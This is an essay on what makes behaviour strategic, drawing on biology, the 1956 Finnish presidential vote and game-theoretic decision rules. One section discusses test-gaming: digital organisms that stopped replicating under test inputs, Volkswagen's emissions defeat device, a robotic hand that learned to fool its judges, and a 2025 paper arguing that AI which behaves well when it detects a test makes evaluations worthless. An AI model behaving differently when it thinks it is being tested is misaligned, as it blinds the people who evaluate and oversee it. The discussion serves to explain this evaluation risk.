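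A biologist might say, perhaps metaphorically, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want that. The biologist's statement describes the behaviour's evolutionary function in the language of motives, and is mistaken only if someone reads it as an account of what goes on in the bee.

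Biologists could avoid the metaphor by talking only about functions. Okasha keeps it because functions belong to single traits, such as a warning call, while goals belong to whole organisms. Treating an organism as an agent therefore implies that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is his precondition for treating organisms as agents. When an organism meets it, the metaphor describes a real pattern that a list of functions would leave out.

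Organisms sometimes lack unity of purpose. Males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that carry a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm with a Y chromosome, so they have far fewer viable sperm than other males. The variant benefits at the fly's expense. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, but the ant gains nothing.

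The ant is also a problem for the outside view, because its behaviour fits the fluke's incentives rather than its own. If we call behaviour strategic because it fits incentives, we have to say whose, and an organism without unity of purpose has no single set of incentives. Okasha argues that organisms have mechanisms that suppress most internal conflict, so the problem is fairly rare.

Other philosophers distrust the whole practice. *Agential thinking* reports that Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian Paranoia" in 2009, and that Dennett complained that the accusation came with neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument. *Biological agency* argues that current biology does not support a stronger thesis, that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity which neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. That criticism does not undermine Okasha's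 defence, since he claims only that the metaphor helps biologists understand what selection has produced.

### Games hidden from their players

In *Hidden Games* (2022), Moshe Hoffman and Erez Yoeli extend the outside view to people. They argue that learning and culture shape our tastes, beliefs and moral feelings until these fit games we don't know we are playing. They use the Hawk-Dove game to explain our sense of rights, and similar reasoning to explain why we admire friends who help without first asking how much they will have to give up. A man on a train who returns to find a stranger in his seat feels wronged and is ready to make a scene, while the stranger feels embarrassed and moves. Neither has worked out the payoffs. But where most people defend what they had first and give way when they come second, anyone who does otherwise gets into fights or loses seats, and people tend to pick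 up the feelings that go with the more successful behaviour.

The replicator equation can describe cultural change as well as genetic change. Suppose people compare their latest payoff with that of someone picked at random and, if the other person did better, copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the replicator equation describes such a population, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Better information doesn't always lead to more rational results. Under the replicator equation, if every strategy is present at the start, any strategy that does worse than some other one against all opponents dies out. In 2011 Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved that two learning rules which require people to know the payoffs of all the available strategies don't always eliminate such strategies.

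Hidden games are harder to verify in people than in animals. A biologist can count a bird's chicks, but a person's payoffs might consist of money, status or friends, so theorists face the same difficulty as economists who have to infer a shopper's goals. People, unlike the cuckoo, can also reason their way to the same behaviour. The best evidence for a hidden game would come from how people's feelings respond when the payoffs change. If learning or culture produced a feeling, it should adjust slowly, as the habitual shopkeeper's prices did, rather than as soon as people hear the news.

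### Weeds that look like rice, and programs that play dead

Barnyard grass is one of the world's worst agricultural weeds. The common form sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but a form found in Asian rice fields grows upright and has green stems, like rice. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes genetic evidence that this rice-like form spread from the Yangtze River region about 1,000 years ago. Farmers there weeded by hand and pulled out whatever didn't look like rice. Biologists call the result Vavilovian mimicry.

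A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one weed in a thousand looks a little more like rice than the rest, and farmers pull out 80 per cent of these lookalikes and 90 per cent of the other weeds. The lookalikes survive at twice the rate, so if all survivors seed equally well, the ratio of lookalikes to other weeds doubles every season. After ten seasons they make up about half the weeds, and the process can repeat with plants that look even more like rice. A forger would produce the same resemblance by asking what the farmer looks for. Here it arises even though the grass has no idea of farmers and the farmers foresee only a cleaner field.

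The mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, suspects this is because American farmers use machines. The mimic benefits little from looking like rice where nobody inspects the plants by eye.

Computer programs have evolved in much the same way. The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete with one another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how he tried to keep them from evolving faster replication so that he could study another effect of mutation. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began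 to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the rates still rose. Organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed a task only part of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test, and if it survived, it could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. The deletions had produced behaviour that learning or reasoning might have produced, but none of the organisms had learned from experience to recognise a test, since a mutant that failed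 did not live to try again.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses both the weeds and the digital organisms in an argument about AI. Developers use tests before release to infer how a system will behave in use. If a harmful system misbehaved at random on 1 per cent of tasks, 1,000 tests without misbehaviour would reduce the odds that a system is harmful from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a system that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test will pass every test, harmful or not, so its results are no evidence about its behaviour in use. The argument works whether the system understands its situation or only behaves as if it did, and Ofria's organisms are a good reason to accept it. The difference still matters for designing a better test, because an organism that responds to one set of inputs may not recognise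 a test with different inputs, while a system that reasons about tests in general might.

### Who or what did the strategic work?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect a test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. The cars behaved much like Ofria's organisms, but the engineers had planned this behaviour, foreseeing the tests and how the cars would perform in them with and without the software. The code only linked signs of a test to an engine setting, and nothing in it represented a regulator, a fine or a sale. If regulators had moved the test from the laboratory to the road, the software would have kept checking for laboratory conditions until the engineers rewrote it.

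On the inside view, the engineers were the strategists and the code was their tool. Training makes it harder to identify the strategist. Kovařík and colleagues mention researchers who trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, rewarding it for behaviour that human judges approved of. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object. The trainers had foresight, but they foresaw a hand that could grasp, and nobody planned the deception. On the outside view, the origin of the behaviour doesn't matter, but it still matters whose incentives the behaviour fits. Volkswagen gained from the passed tests and the cars did not, whereas the weeds and the digital organisms left more descendants of their own.

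Critics of the outside view can therefore object that if selection produced the whole fit between behaviour and incentives, selection seems to be the strategist, and the organism only carries out the result, like a clerk reading out another player's chess moves.

Selection has no aim, however, and a variant that leaves fewer offspring now won't spread just because it would be useful to later generations. Selection can therefore leave a whole population worse off. In the Hawk-Dove game, each member of an all-Dove population gets a payoff of 1, but once a Hawk appears, selection leads to a mixture in which everybody gets half as much. Selection also works over generations, so it cannot respond to a particular fox. It may have produced the tendency of the piping plover, a shorebird, to draw predators away from its young by pretending to have a broken wing, but the bird itself has to watch the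 predator and adjust the display to where the predator is and how it moves.

This reply shows that the behaviour is the organism's own, but not that the organism worked out why to behave that way. The emissions software also responded immediately to what it detected. Anyone who thinks a strategist must have worked out the reasons for its behaviour will say that nobody did so in the rice fields. The plover may be different. As Okasha reports, the biologist Carolyn Ristau argues that only a desire to lead the intruder away explains how precise and well timed the display is, and other researchers make a similar case for jays that hide food from their rivals.

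## The inside view: acting strategically means choosing by expected consequences

Political parties leave better evidence of what they expect their actions to achieve than a displaying plover does. In 1956 an electoral college of 300 members chose the president of Finland. Three candidates stood in the second-to-last ballot: the Agrarian Urho Kekkonen, the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm and the conservative incumbent, Juho Kusti Paasikivi. The top two would advance to the final ballot. The Communists, who had 56 votes, supported Kekkonen and intensely disliked Fagerholm, yet 42 of them voted for Fagerholm and only 14 for Kekkonen.

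The Communists had not split, as Tsebelis (1990) explains. They voted to keep Paasikivi out of the final round because Kekkonen could beat Fagerholm there but would have lost to Paasikivi.

| | Actual votes | Votes if all Communists had backed Kekkonen |
|---|---|---|
| Kekkonen | 102 | 144 |
| Fagerholm | 114 | 72 |
| Paasikivi | 84 | 84 |

Paasikivi came last and dropped out, and Kekkonen won the final by 151 votes to 149. If all the Communists had voted for Kekkonen, their favourite, he would have faced Paasikivi in the final instead. Paasikivi would then have added the 72 Socialist votes to his own and won by 156 to 144.

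Even the way the Communists divided their votes makes sense. Without them, Kekkonen had 88 votes, Paasikivi 84 and Fagerholm 72. Thirteen Communist votes would have lifted Fagerholm above Paasikivi, so the 42 they gave him left a wide margin, and the other 14 protected Kekkonen's narrow lead over Paasikivi. The plan could still have failed. Besides his 88 votes and the Communists' 56, Kekkonen needed seven more in the final, and he got exactly seven. If two of those seven electors had chosen Fagerholm, the Communists would have helped to elect a man they couldn't stand.

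Voting for Fagerholm achieved nothing the Communists wanted on that ballot and was worth doing only because of the final ballot they expected to follow. Tsebelis defines a strategic vote as one that goes against the voter's preferences in some round "in order to assure a more preferred final outcome". The words "in order to" make the voter's purpose part of the definition. An elector who voted for Fagerholm by mistake would have helped Kekkonen just as much, but his vote would not have been strategic.

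The definition may also exclude some of the 42 electors. Communist parties expected members to obey party decisions, so some of the electors may have voted as they were told without thinking about the final. On the inside view, the strategists were the people who worked out the plan, and an elector who merely obeyed was carrying it out, much as Volkswagen's software carried out the engineers' plan.

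The Socialists could have stopped Kekkonen by withdrawing Fagerholm, which would have left Paasikivi to face him. Tsebelis argues that their leaders had good reason not to, because they would have had to explain to their activists why they were giving up a successful candidate. Perhaps the leaders did weigh this, or perhaps they were simply loyal to Fagerholm, since the votes are consistent with both explanations. Tsebelis assumes that parties pursue their goals rationally and, when one seems not to, looks for another contest it was trying to win. This method can attribute plans to people who never made them, as well as uncover real ones.

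### Reasons why and reasons for which

Dennett's free-floating rationales are reasons why something happens, whereas the inside view is about the reasons for which somebody acts. These two kinds of reason can differ in people as well as in cuckoos. *Can affordances be reasons?* (Starzak and Schlicht, 2023) gives the example of Albert, who misses a meeting because he forgot about it. His forgetting explains his absence, but it wasn't his reason for staying away.

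Supporters of the inside view hold that "strategic" describes the reasons for which an agent acts. Lune's philosophy thesis *A Theory of Strategy* (2003) compares military, business and game-theoretic uses of the word, and defines strategic behaviour as using reconnaissance and predictive deliberation to find more rewarding ways of acting. A definition alone won't persuade anyone who prefers the outside view, so the inside view needs arguments that expected consequences help explain how agents act.

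### Being wrong about results

Alice is waiting for the 9:05 bus to her university. The stop has no timetable, and she doesn't know that the company cancelled the service yesterday. Waiting won't get her there, but she isn't being irrational. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, use this example to argue that fallible rational agents must have mental representations. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

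1. Alice is instrumentally rational, meaning that she chooses suitable means to her goals.
2. If a rational agent represents her situation well enough, she chooses means that are likely to work.
3. Alice has chosen a means that is not likely to work.
4. Therefore, Alice does not represent her situation well enough.

Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that she misrepresents it, and only an agent that can represent things can misrepresent them. They make the same point about a dog that digs for a bone its owner has already removed, so the argument doesn't depend on language.

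The steps are valid, but the fourth step would also be true of an agent that represented nothing. To rule this out, we need a further reason to think that a false belief best explains the failure. We have one in Alice's case, because she remembers the bus coming at 9:05 and would presumably leave if somebody told her about the cancellation. The habitual shopkeeper's price wars with foreigners also fail, but his score for fighting accurately records his past takings, and nothing in the story requires him to believe anything false about the newcomers.

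Bielecka and Miłkowski's standard is also lower than the inside view's. They accept that habitual and even instinctive actions can be instrumentally rational, and they don't require planning. Their argument supports the inside view only when the agent is mistaken about what an action will lead to. Alice makes this kind of mistake, since she expects waiting to end in a bus ride. The calculating shopkeeper does too, if he fights the foreigners because of a false rumour.

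The argument challenges Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who predicted Alice's behaviour by assuming that she was rational and had only true beliefs would expect her to walk or take another bus. Dennett admitted that such mistakes leave a gap in the intentional stance's account of behaviour. Bielecka and Miłkowski fill it by attributing a false belief to Alice, which makes her behaviour reasonable. But they concede that they have no general argument against people who regard all such beliefs, and rationality itself, as useful fictions.

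### Thinking about how others will decide

Strategists also have to deal with other people's choices. Morton (2001), in *Psychology for Cooperators*, discusses a game that we can illustrate with Ana and Ben, who are each deciding whether to spend the day in town or at the beach. Ana only wants to be where Ben is. Ben prefers the beach whether or not she comes, though he would enjoy her company there. In each cell, Ana's payoff comes first.

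| | Ben goes to town | Ben goes to the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to town | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ana goes to the beach | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ben can decide without thinking about Ana, because the beach is better for him whatever she does. Ana can't decide from her own payoffs alone. She has to work out from Ben's payoffs that he will choose the beach, and then go there herself.

Morton starts from the premise that people have to cooperate but lack the fixed social routines that govern when some animals share, defer or punish. People therefore have to think out what to do. The best choice for each person often depends on what others decide, and others decide by reasoning from what they want. Morton concludes that strategic thinking is impossible without concepts that represent this reasoning and its outcomes. Other concepts could replace our own, such as "motive" and "belief", but only if they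 served the same function.

He then considers an agent who seems to need no such concepts because an infallible oracle tells her the best action in any situation. Suppose Ana asks what she should do if Ben could only go to town, and the oracle answers "town". She asks the same about the beach, and it answers "beach". She knows from this that her best choice depends on his. When she asks about the actual situation, it answers "beach", so Ben must be going there. Morton infers that Ben must prefer the beach wherever Ana goes, since otherwise she would have no single best choice. Ana has therefore learned something about Ben's preferences, although the oracle never mentioned them. In more complicated games, she could also work out what Ben believes and what he thinks about her own reasoning.

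This result shows only that Ana could work out Ben's preferences. She would do just as well by following the oracle's advice and asking nothing more. Morton allows that the oracle might be only an ability to pick up cues that happen to correlate with the best choice. Ana might have learned to go to the beach whenever Ben carries a towel, and that would be enough on the outside view. But she couldn't use that cue to decide what to do if the beach were closed. Morton's argument is therefore strongest for an agent who knows what would be best in many situations, including imaginary ones, and much weaker for one who does well in a single familiar game.

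Another of Morton's examples shows how the two views can disagree about the same person. He imagines an aunt, Florence, who set fire to a salesman's office after he sold her a defective truck. She paid a large fine and never got her money back. But few people tried to cheat her afterwards, because nobody could predict her rages. On the outside view, her temper might count as a good strategy, like the madness of an elephant in musth. On the inside view, her temper was useful, but she acted strategically only if she lit the fire to frighten the next salesman.

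### Levels of rationality

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes levels of rationality in creatures without language. At the lowest level, a situation triggers a fixed response, and we can ask only whether the creature benefits from having it. At the next, the creature selects among available actions, such as fighting and fleeing, without reasoning about where each would lead. At the highest, it chooses based on beliefs about consequences. The customary shopkeeper belongs roughly at the lowest level, the habitual one in the middle and the calculating one at the top.

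We can reconstruct the case for this ranking as follows. A choice is reasonable from the agent's own point of view only if the agent has a belief that counts in favour of it. When an agent acts to get a result, the relevant belief is about what the action will cause. So only an agent with such beliefs can be rational in the fullest sense. The inside view also places strategic behaviour at this highest level, but Bermúdez's ranking doesn't establish that. Someone who holds the outside view could accept all three levels and say that strategists exist at each.

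The highest level is not limited to humans. According to Butterfill's (2004) *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, Bermúdez holds that some animals and infants really think, by which he means that they have structured representations and reason about the consequences of actions. But he argues that they cannot have thoughts containing "not" or "every", because such thoughts require the ability to think about whether other thoughts are true, which in turn requires sentences. An ape could have only a simpler substitute for negation, which applies to a predicate and not to a whole sentence. For example, it might think of a rival as absent but be unable to think that it is false that the rival is there.

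If Bermúdez is right, an animal could foresee that fighting would drive a rival away but could not think "if I don't fight, every rival will come". Butterfill objects that Bermúdez states his first premise without arguing for it, and that it isn't clear how thinking "the cat is not here" involves thinking about the truth of thoughts. The inside view is compatible with either position, because it requires an agent to have expectations about results but doesn't specify how complicated those expectations can be.

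### Evidence for a theory and what the theory is about

Dietrich and List argue from ordinary scientific practice that economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real, whereas an economist could accept everything so far and still treat them as convenient summaries of choices. Their first premise is that the best theories of economic decisions include preferences and beliefs, or at least mathematical functions that play the same roles. The second is that scientists provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The third is that economics is a normal science.

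Dietrich and List respond to the obvious objection that economists observe only choices by distinguishing the evidence for a theory from what must exist for the theory to be true. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still learn about preferences. The term "revealed preference" even suggests this, since a choice can reveal a preference only if the two are different.

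Their distinction matters most when several explanations fit the same choices. In a version of Sen's example, a guest takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, and the small one when the large one has gone. She may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want her host to think well of her. Both explanations fit her choices, but they might lead us to expect different behaviour when the host leaves the room. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a fact about which explanation is right even before anyone has the evidence to decide.

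This is a good argument against dismissing beliefs just because nobody can see them. It doesn't show that every agent whose behaviour fits the theory has beliefs, because the first premise depends on which theory explains that agent best. The best explanation of the customary shopkeeper's prices is that grocers who shared the market lost their shops, which involves no beliefs about deterrence. It also doesn't follow from the argument that a person who has beliefs used them to compare actions. An elector may believe that Paasikivi would win the final and still vote for Fagerholm only because the party told him to.

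### How much foresight is enough?

The inside view does not require conscious calculation, and it would be easy to refute if it did. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite experiments in which people held back a response after a signal they did not consciously notice. They argue that the processes behind such adjustments can represent a situation and correct mistakes without the person's awareness. A simpler example is Lune's description of automatically guided vehicles that deliver parts along a car assembly line. An onboard computer works out the consequences of delivering the parts in different orders and picks the best sequence. This is the kind of planning the inside view requires, whether or not anything in the vehicle is conscious.

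It is harder to say whether somebody can plan without any forecast. In *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, Andreou (2004) describes myopic planners, who form an intention for later without asking whether they will then be able to carry it out or have good reason to. For instance, somebody might sit down intending to watch one television programme and then go to bed, without considering whether she will get up when it ends. If she has no early start the next day, and would rather stay up late than miss the programme, she does not need to predict whether she will stop after one.

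Andreou's main example is a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will get the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it even if you then refuse. Many philosophers think a rational person couldn't win the money, because she would foresee that she would have no reason to drink and so couldn't intend to. Others think she could, because it would be rational to stick to an intention that paid so well. Andreou points out that she might form the intention without thinking about the next afternoon. She gains from having it whether or not she drinks, so she has no practical need to predict what she will do.

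A similar plan might help a shopkeeper who wants to deter a rival. Suppose rivals can tell what he intends, and consider a single year in which he earns 10 if he is alone, 5 if he shares the market and 2 if he fights. If his intention to fight keeps the rival away with probability *q*, and he fights if the rival enters anyway, he can expect to earn 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*). This is more than the 5 he would earn by sharing if *q* exceeds 3/8. He would expect to earn even more if he backed down when the rival entered. So if *q* exceeds 3/8, he can resolve to fight without asking whether he really would. A shopkeeper who knew Selten's argument might be unable to form this intention, since Andreou grants that nobody can intend to do something she is sure she won't do.

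Myopic planning is therefore a reason to limit what the inside view demands, but it still involves foresight. The shopkeeper doesn't predict his own later behaviour, but he expects his intention to influence the rival. The person who accepts the billionaire's offer expects a million dollars. Andreou's planners leave out forecasts only when the forecasts make no difference to what they should do. A planner considering an investment with a penalty for early withdrawal would ask herself whether she was likely to need the money.

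Some philosophers think that an agent needs even less. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts for them or being able to use them in other contexts. Its perceptions must combine with its intentions to make an action appropriate, rather than trigger the same response every time, and there must be some standard that the action can fail to meet. A dog that goes through an open gate when it wants to get out, and otherwise ignores the gate, might qualify. On the inside view, however, the dog acts strategically only if it also compares what it expects from leaving with what it expects from staying, which Hurley's conditions don't require.

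### Quick and skilled action

Starzak and Schlicht criticize the idea that people act for a reason only if they explicitly endorse it. Their example is a professional footballer who takes the ball to the left of a defender. She acts for reasons, although she has no time to endorse them. Starzak and Schlicht explore an alternative based on affordances, which are opportunities for action that surroundings offer to a particular agent. A gap on the left may be an opportunity for a fast player but not for a slow one. Researchers who favour this approach often reject mental representations altogether. If these researchers are right, the player can respond intelligently to the gap without forecasting anything, and the inside view seems to imply that some of the best players in the world are not strategic.

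Part of the answer is that an action can depend on an expectation even if its parts don't. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó 2023) gives the example of catching a ball. We can explain each small movement by nerves and muscles alone, but to explain why someone catches the ball, we have to mention where she thinks it is and that she wants to catch it. Likewise, the footballer doesn't have to foresee the result of every touch, as long as she goes left because she expects the defender to be slow on that side. If her coach told her at half-time that a faster defender had come on, she would go right without first having to lose the ball a few times.

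An agent can also plan long before acting. A player who works out how to beat a particular defender, and practises until she can do it without thinking, is carrying out her own plan during the match. If her coach designed the drills and she learned only to respond with certain footwork when a defender leans to one side, the strategy was the coach's. The inside view then has to call her play skilful but not strategic, which will sound harsh to anyone who has watched her.

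A more serious difficulty is that the spectators and even the player may not know which description is correct. Asking her may not help because, as Starzak and Schlicht note, a good deal of evidence suggests that people often make up reasons for their actions afterwards. On the inside view, therefore, we may often be unable to say with confidence whether someone acted strategically. This is inconvenient for an economist or a coach, but it doesn't show that the distinction is unreal.

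### Representation on the cheap

The opposite objection is that once unconscious expectations are allowed, almost anything has them, so attributing them to a general explains little about how the general acts. Melis and Monsó make a similar objection about rationality. If efficiently pursuing a goal is enough to be rational, the workings of a digestive system may qualify. On Dennett's account, even a thermostat can count as a rational agent with a belief about the room's temperature.

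The Watt governor is a useful test case. Its two spinning balls rise as a steam engine speeds up and partly close a valve, which slows the engine down. Lune is willing to call such a device an agent. Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that it represents anything in the relevant sense. The position of the balls carries information about the engine's speed, but nothing in the governor responds to whether that information is accurate. They think a more advanced controller could count as representing if it compared two independent speed gauges and made a correction when the gauges disagreed. They are similarly cautious about artificial neural networks. Training adjusts a network by measuring its errors, but many networks stay fixed once in use and no longer detect errors.

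Their standard excludes the governor for a good reason, but the inside view also needs a standard for representing consequences. A controller with two gauges may represent the engine's present speed without representing what would happen if the valve closed. But a shopkeeper who acts on a false forecast has represented a consequence, even if he goes bankrupt the same day and never discovers his mistake.

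Stored values are the hardest case because they could be said to represent consequences, which would mean that the habitual shopkeeper has foresight. His score for fighting helps decide what he does, and it can be out of date. But it records only how well fighting has worked, not the traders' fear that made it work, so news about the newcomers cannot correct it.

Representing consequences does help explain behaviour, however, because news can correct a forecast. Someone who credits a shopkeeper with foresight predicts that he will change his behaviour when he learns something new about the results, before he has experienced any of them. Psychologists test animals on the same principle. The prediction would be wrong about the governor and the habitual shopkeeper. The calculating shopkeeper would stop fighting if he learned that the street was to be demolished next year, or that his only likely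 rival had emigrated. An inherited custom could imitate any one such change, but a shopkeeper without foresight would need a separate custom for each piece of news.

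## A view between the two: what a decision rule must take into account

News can change a decision only if the decision depends on what the news is about. This suggests a third view, on which whether behaviour is strategic depends on the information a rule must use to produce the agent's choices. Like the outside view, this view leaves out the agent's psychology. But one stretch of well-suited behaviour is not enough to show that an agent is strategic, because rules that produce the same choices in one situation can produce different choices in another.

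The clearest statement of this view is Wright and Leyton-Brown's formal distinction between strategic and nonstrategic behaviour. The distinction concerns the information an agent needs about other players' incentives, which is the second of the two demands in the technical literature. It involves foresight about the effects of the agent's own actions only indirectly.

The wording of a decision rule doesn't show whether the rule takes other agents into account. A grocer who always stocks whatever would earn him the most if everything went well seems to ignore his rivals. But he would stock exactly the same goods if he were convinced that his rivals would do whatever suited him best, and chose his best response to that belief. The two rules always lead to the same choices, though only the second mentions beliefs about others.

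### Changing only the rival's payoffs

Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore define a behavioural model as a function that takes any game and returns a probability for each of one player's actions. The games can be written as finite tables, and all players choose once, at the same time.

Suppose the grocer and a rival must each order either cheese or fish for the week, without knowing what the other has ordered. The grocer's payoff comes first in each cell.

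| | Rival orders cheese | Rival orders fish |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer orders cheese | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Grocer orders fish | 5, 3 | 1, 0 |

The rival does better with cheese whatever the grocer orders. If the rival is self-interested, he will order it, and the grocer's best response is fish, which earns 5 instead of 2. Then the rival's brother buys a fishing boat, which adds 5 to both of the rival's payoffs from fish. The grocer's payoffs haven't changed, but the rival now does better with fish, so the grocer's best response is cheese, which earns 3 instead of 1.

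A cautious grocer, who takes the action with the best worst case, doesn't move. Cheese earns him at least 2 and fish might earn only 1, so he orders cheese with or without the boat. Here is what five rules would have him order:

| The grocer's rule | Before the boat | After the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Cheese | Cheese |
| Best best case | Fish | Fish |
| Smallest possible regret | Fish | Fish |
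| Highest total for both traders | Fish | Cheese |
| Best response to a self-interested rival | Fish | Cheese |

(Regret is the difference between what he earns and what he could have earned, given the rival's order. It is at most 2 with fish and 3 with cheese.)

A rule is other responsive if the player behaves differently in at least one pair of games where his own payoffs are identical. The last two rules in the table meet this condition. But a grocer who aims for the highest total payoff for both traders is being generous, which isn't the same as being strategic, so Wright and Leyton-Brown added a second condition about the player's own interests.

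An action is strictly dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the other players do, and strictly dominated if some alternative does better than it whatever they do. In the 2020 version of the paper, a rule is dominance responsive if the player always behaves differently in two games when the same action is dominant in one and dominated in the other. This condition is so weak that, in games with two actions, even a player who always chose the dominated one would satisfy it. In a revised version, Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced it with "domination aversion", which requires that a player hardly ever take an action once some alternative beats it by a large enough margin.

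A rule that meets both conditions is strategic, or "weakly strategic" in the revised terminology. The conditions are deliberately easy to meet because their purpose is to identify rules that are certainly nonstrategic. Failing either one is enough to show that a rule is nonstrategic, but meeting both shows only that it might involve strategic reasoning.

### One number for each outcome

Wright and Leyton-Brown show that elementary models, a class of decision rules, are nonstrategic. A player with such a rule gives each outcome a score, a single number computed from the payoffs in that outcome alone. He then chooses using only the table of scores, which he may process in any way. The first three rules in the list use the player's own payoff as the score, and the fourth uses the sum of the payoffs.

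The definition must exclude scores that encode both players' payoffs in a single number. For example, if payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the score is 100 times the grocer's payoff plus the rival's payoff, a score of 503 means 5 for the grocer and 3 for the rival. The score must therefore either depend on only one player's payoff or combine the payoffs so that nobody can recover them. A sum meets this requirement, since a total of 7 could come from 3 and 4 or from 1,003 and −996.

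The main theorem is that, among dominance responsive rules, the strategic ones are exactly those that are not elementary. The revised paper has the same result for domination aversion. To see why an elementary rule can't be strategic, suppose first that the score is the player's own payoff. Changing the rival's payoffs then changes no score, so it can't change the choice, and the rule is not other responsive.

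If the score mixes the payoffs, as a sum does, some outcomes that differ in the player's own payoff will have the same score. For example, 6 for the grocer and 1 for the rival add up to 7, and so do 2 and 5. Imagining two games, cheese always leads to the first outcome and fish to the second in one, and they are swapped in the other. Cheese is dominant for the grocer in the first game and dominated in the second. Every score in both games is 7, so he can't tell the games apart and must behave identically in both, which breaks the condition about his own interests.

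The other half of the theorem is easier. If a rule never responds to other players' payoffs, we could set all of those payoffs to zero without changing any choice. The rule then needs only the player's own payoffs, so it is elementary.

Combining elementary rules can undo this result, depending on how we combine them. Suppose the grocer tosses a coin each week to choose between the cautious rule and the highest-total rule. His choices now depend partly on the rival's payoffs. But half the time he would still accept a ruinous loss if it brought the rival a larger gain, so he isn't strategic. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no weighted mixture of elementary rules is strategic.

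Suppose instead that the grocer applies the rules in sequence. If one of his actions is dominated, he rejects it; otherwise he goes for the highest total. He never takes a dominated action, and he responds to the boat, so he passes both tests. He has in effect used two numbers for each outcome, his own payoff and the total, and subtracting the first from the second gives the rival's payoff. The 2020 paper found even much more general combinations nonstrategic, but only by assuming that the scores don't jointly reveal the payoffs in this way.

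Even so, the sequence is a poor substitute for thinking about the rival. If the rival earned 10 instead of 2 when both ordered cheese, and there were no boat, he would certainly order cheese and the grocer's best response would still be fish. A grocer following the sequence would order cheese, because the total would be 12. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no finite sequence of elementary rules reproduces Nash equilibrium or any other standard model of strategic play in every game.

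### Where strategic reasoning starts

They needed a boundary because of the level-*k* model, which economists use to explain behaviour such as people's choices in number-guessing games. A level-0 player chooses without reasoning about anyone else. A level-1 player believes that all the others are at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player does the same but believes they are at level 1, and so on.

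Level 0 usually means choosing at random. A level-1 grocer therefore expects his rival to order cheese or fish with equal probability. Fish would earn him 3 on average and cheese 2.5, so he orders fish both before and after the boat. A level-2 grocer expects his rival to be level 1 and to switch from cheese to fish after the boat, so he himself switches from fish to cheese. Strategic behaviour therefore starts at level 2 when level 0 is random.

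The starting point changes if we define level 0 differently. Suppose level-0 players choose the option with the highest possible payoff. The rival then chooses cheese before the boat, which could earn him 3, and fish after it, which could earn him 6. Now even a level-1 grocer has to consider the rival's payoffs, and the grocer switches from fish to cheese.

Richer versions of level 0 often predict people's choices much better than random play does, but a version that is too rich may already contain the reasoning that higher levels are meant to add. GameNet, a neural network that predicts how people play unfamiliar games, learns its level 0 from data. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) showed that this supposedly nonstrategic level could, with suitable settings, best respond (with some errors) to an opponent who chooses the action with the highest possible payoff. This helps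 explain why extra levels of reasoning had not improved GameNet's predictions. It also means that counting only the levels above such a network could underestimate how many steps of reasoning people take. d'Eon and colleagues designed a replacement restricted to nonstrategic rules, which required a definition of what to exclude.

### Tables, chess players and inherited rules

The definition works well for this purpose, but it has some odd consequences as a general account of strategic behaviour. A game with two players, two actions each and whole-number payoffs from 0 to 9 has eight payoffs, so there are 100 million such games. An ordinary computer could store the level-2 choice for every one, and a clerk who looked up the answers would pass both tests on these games without foreseeing anything.

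A defender of the view can reply that the clerk must read off the rival's payoffs to find the right entry, so his rule really does use them. This is correct, and it shows how little the view has to do with foresight. Somebody who holds the inside view would credit whoever compiled the table, not the clerk. (A similar table is a standard objection to theorems that infer a model of the world from broad competence.)

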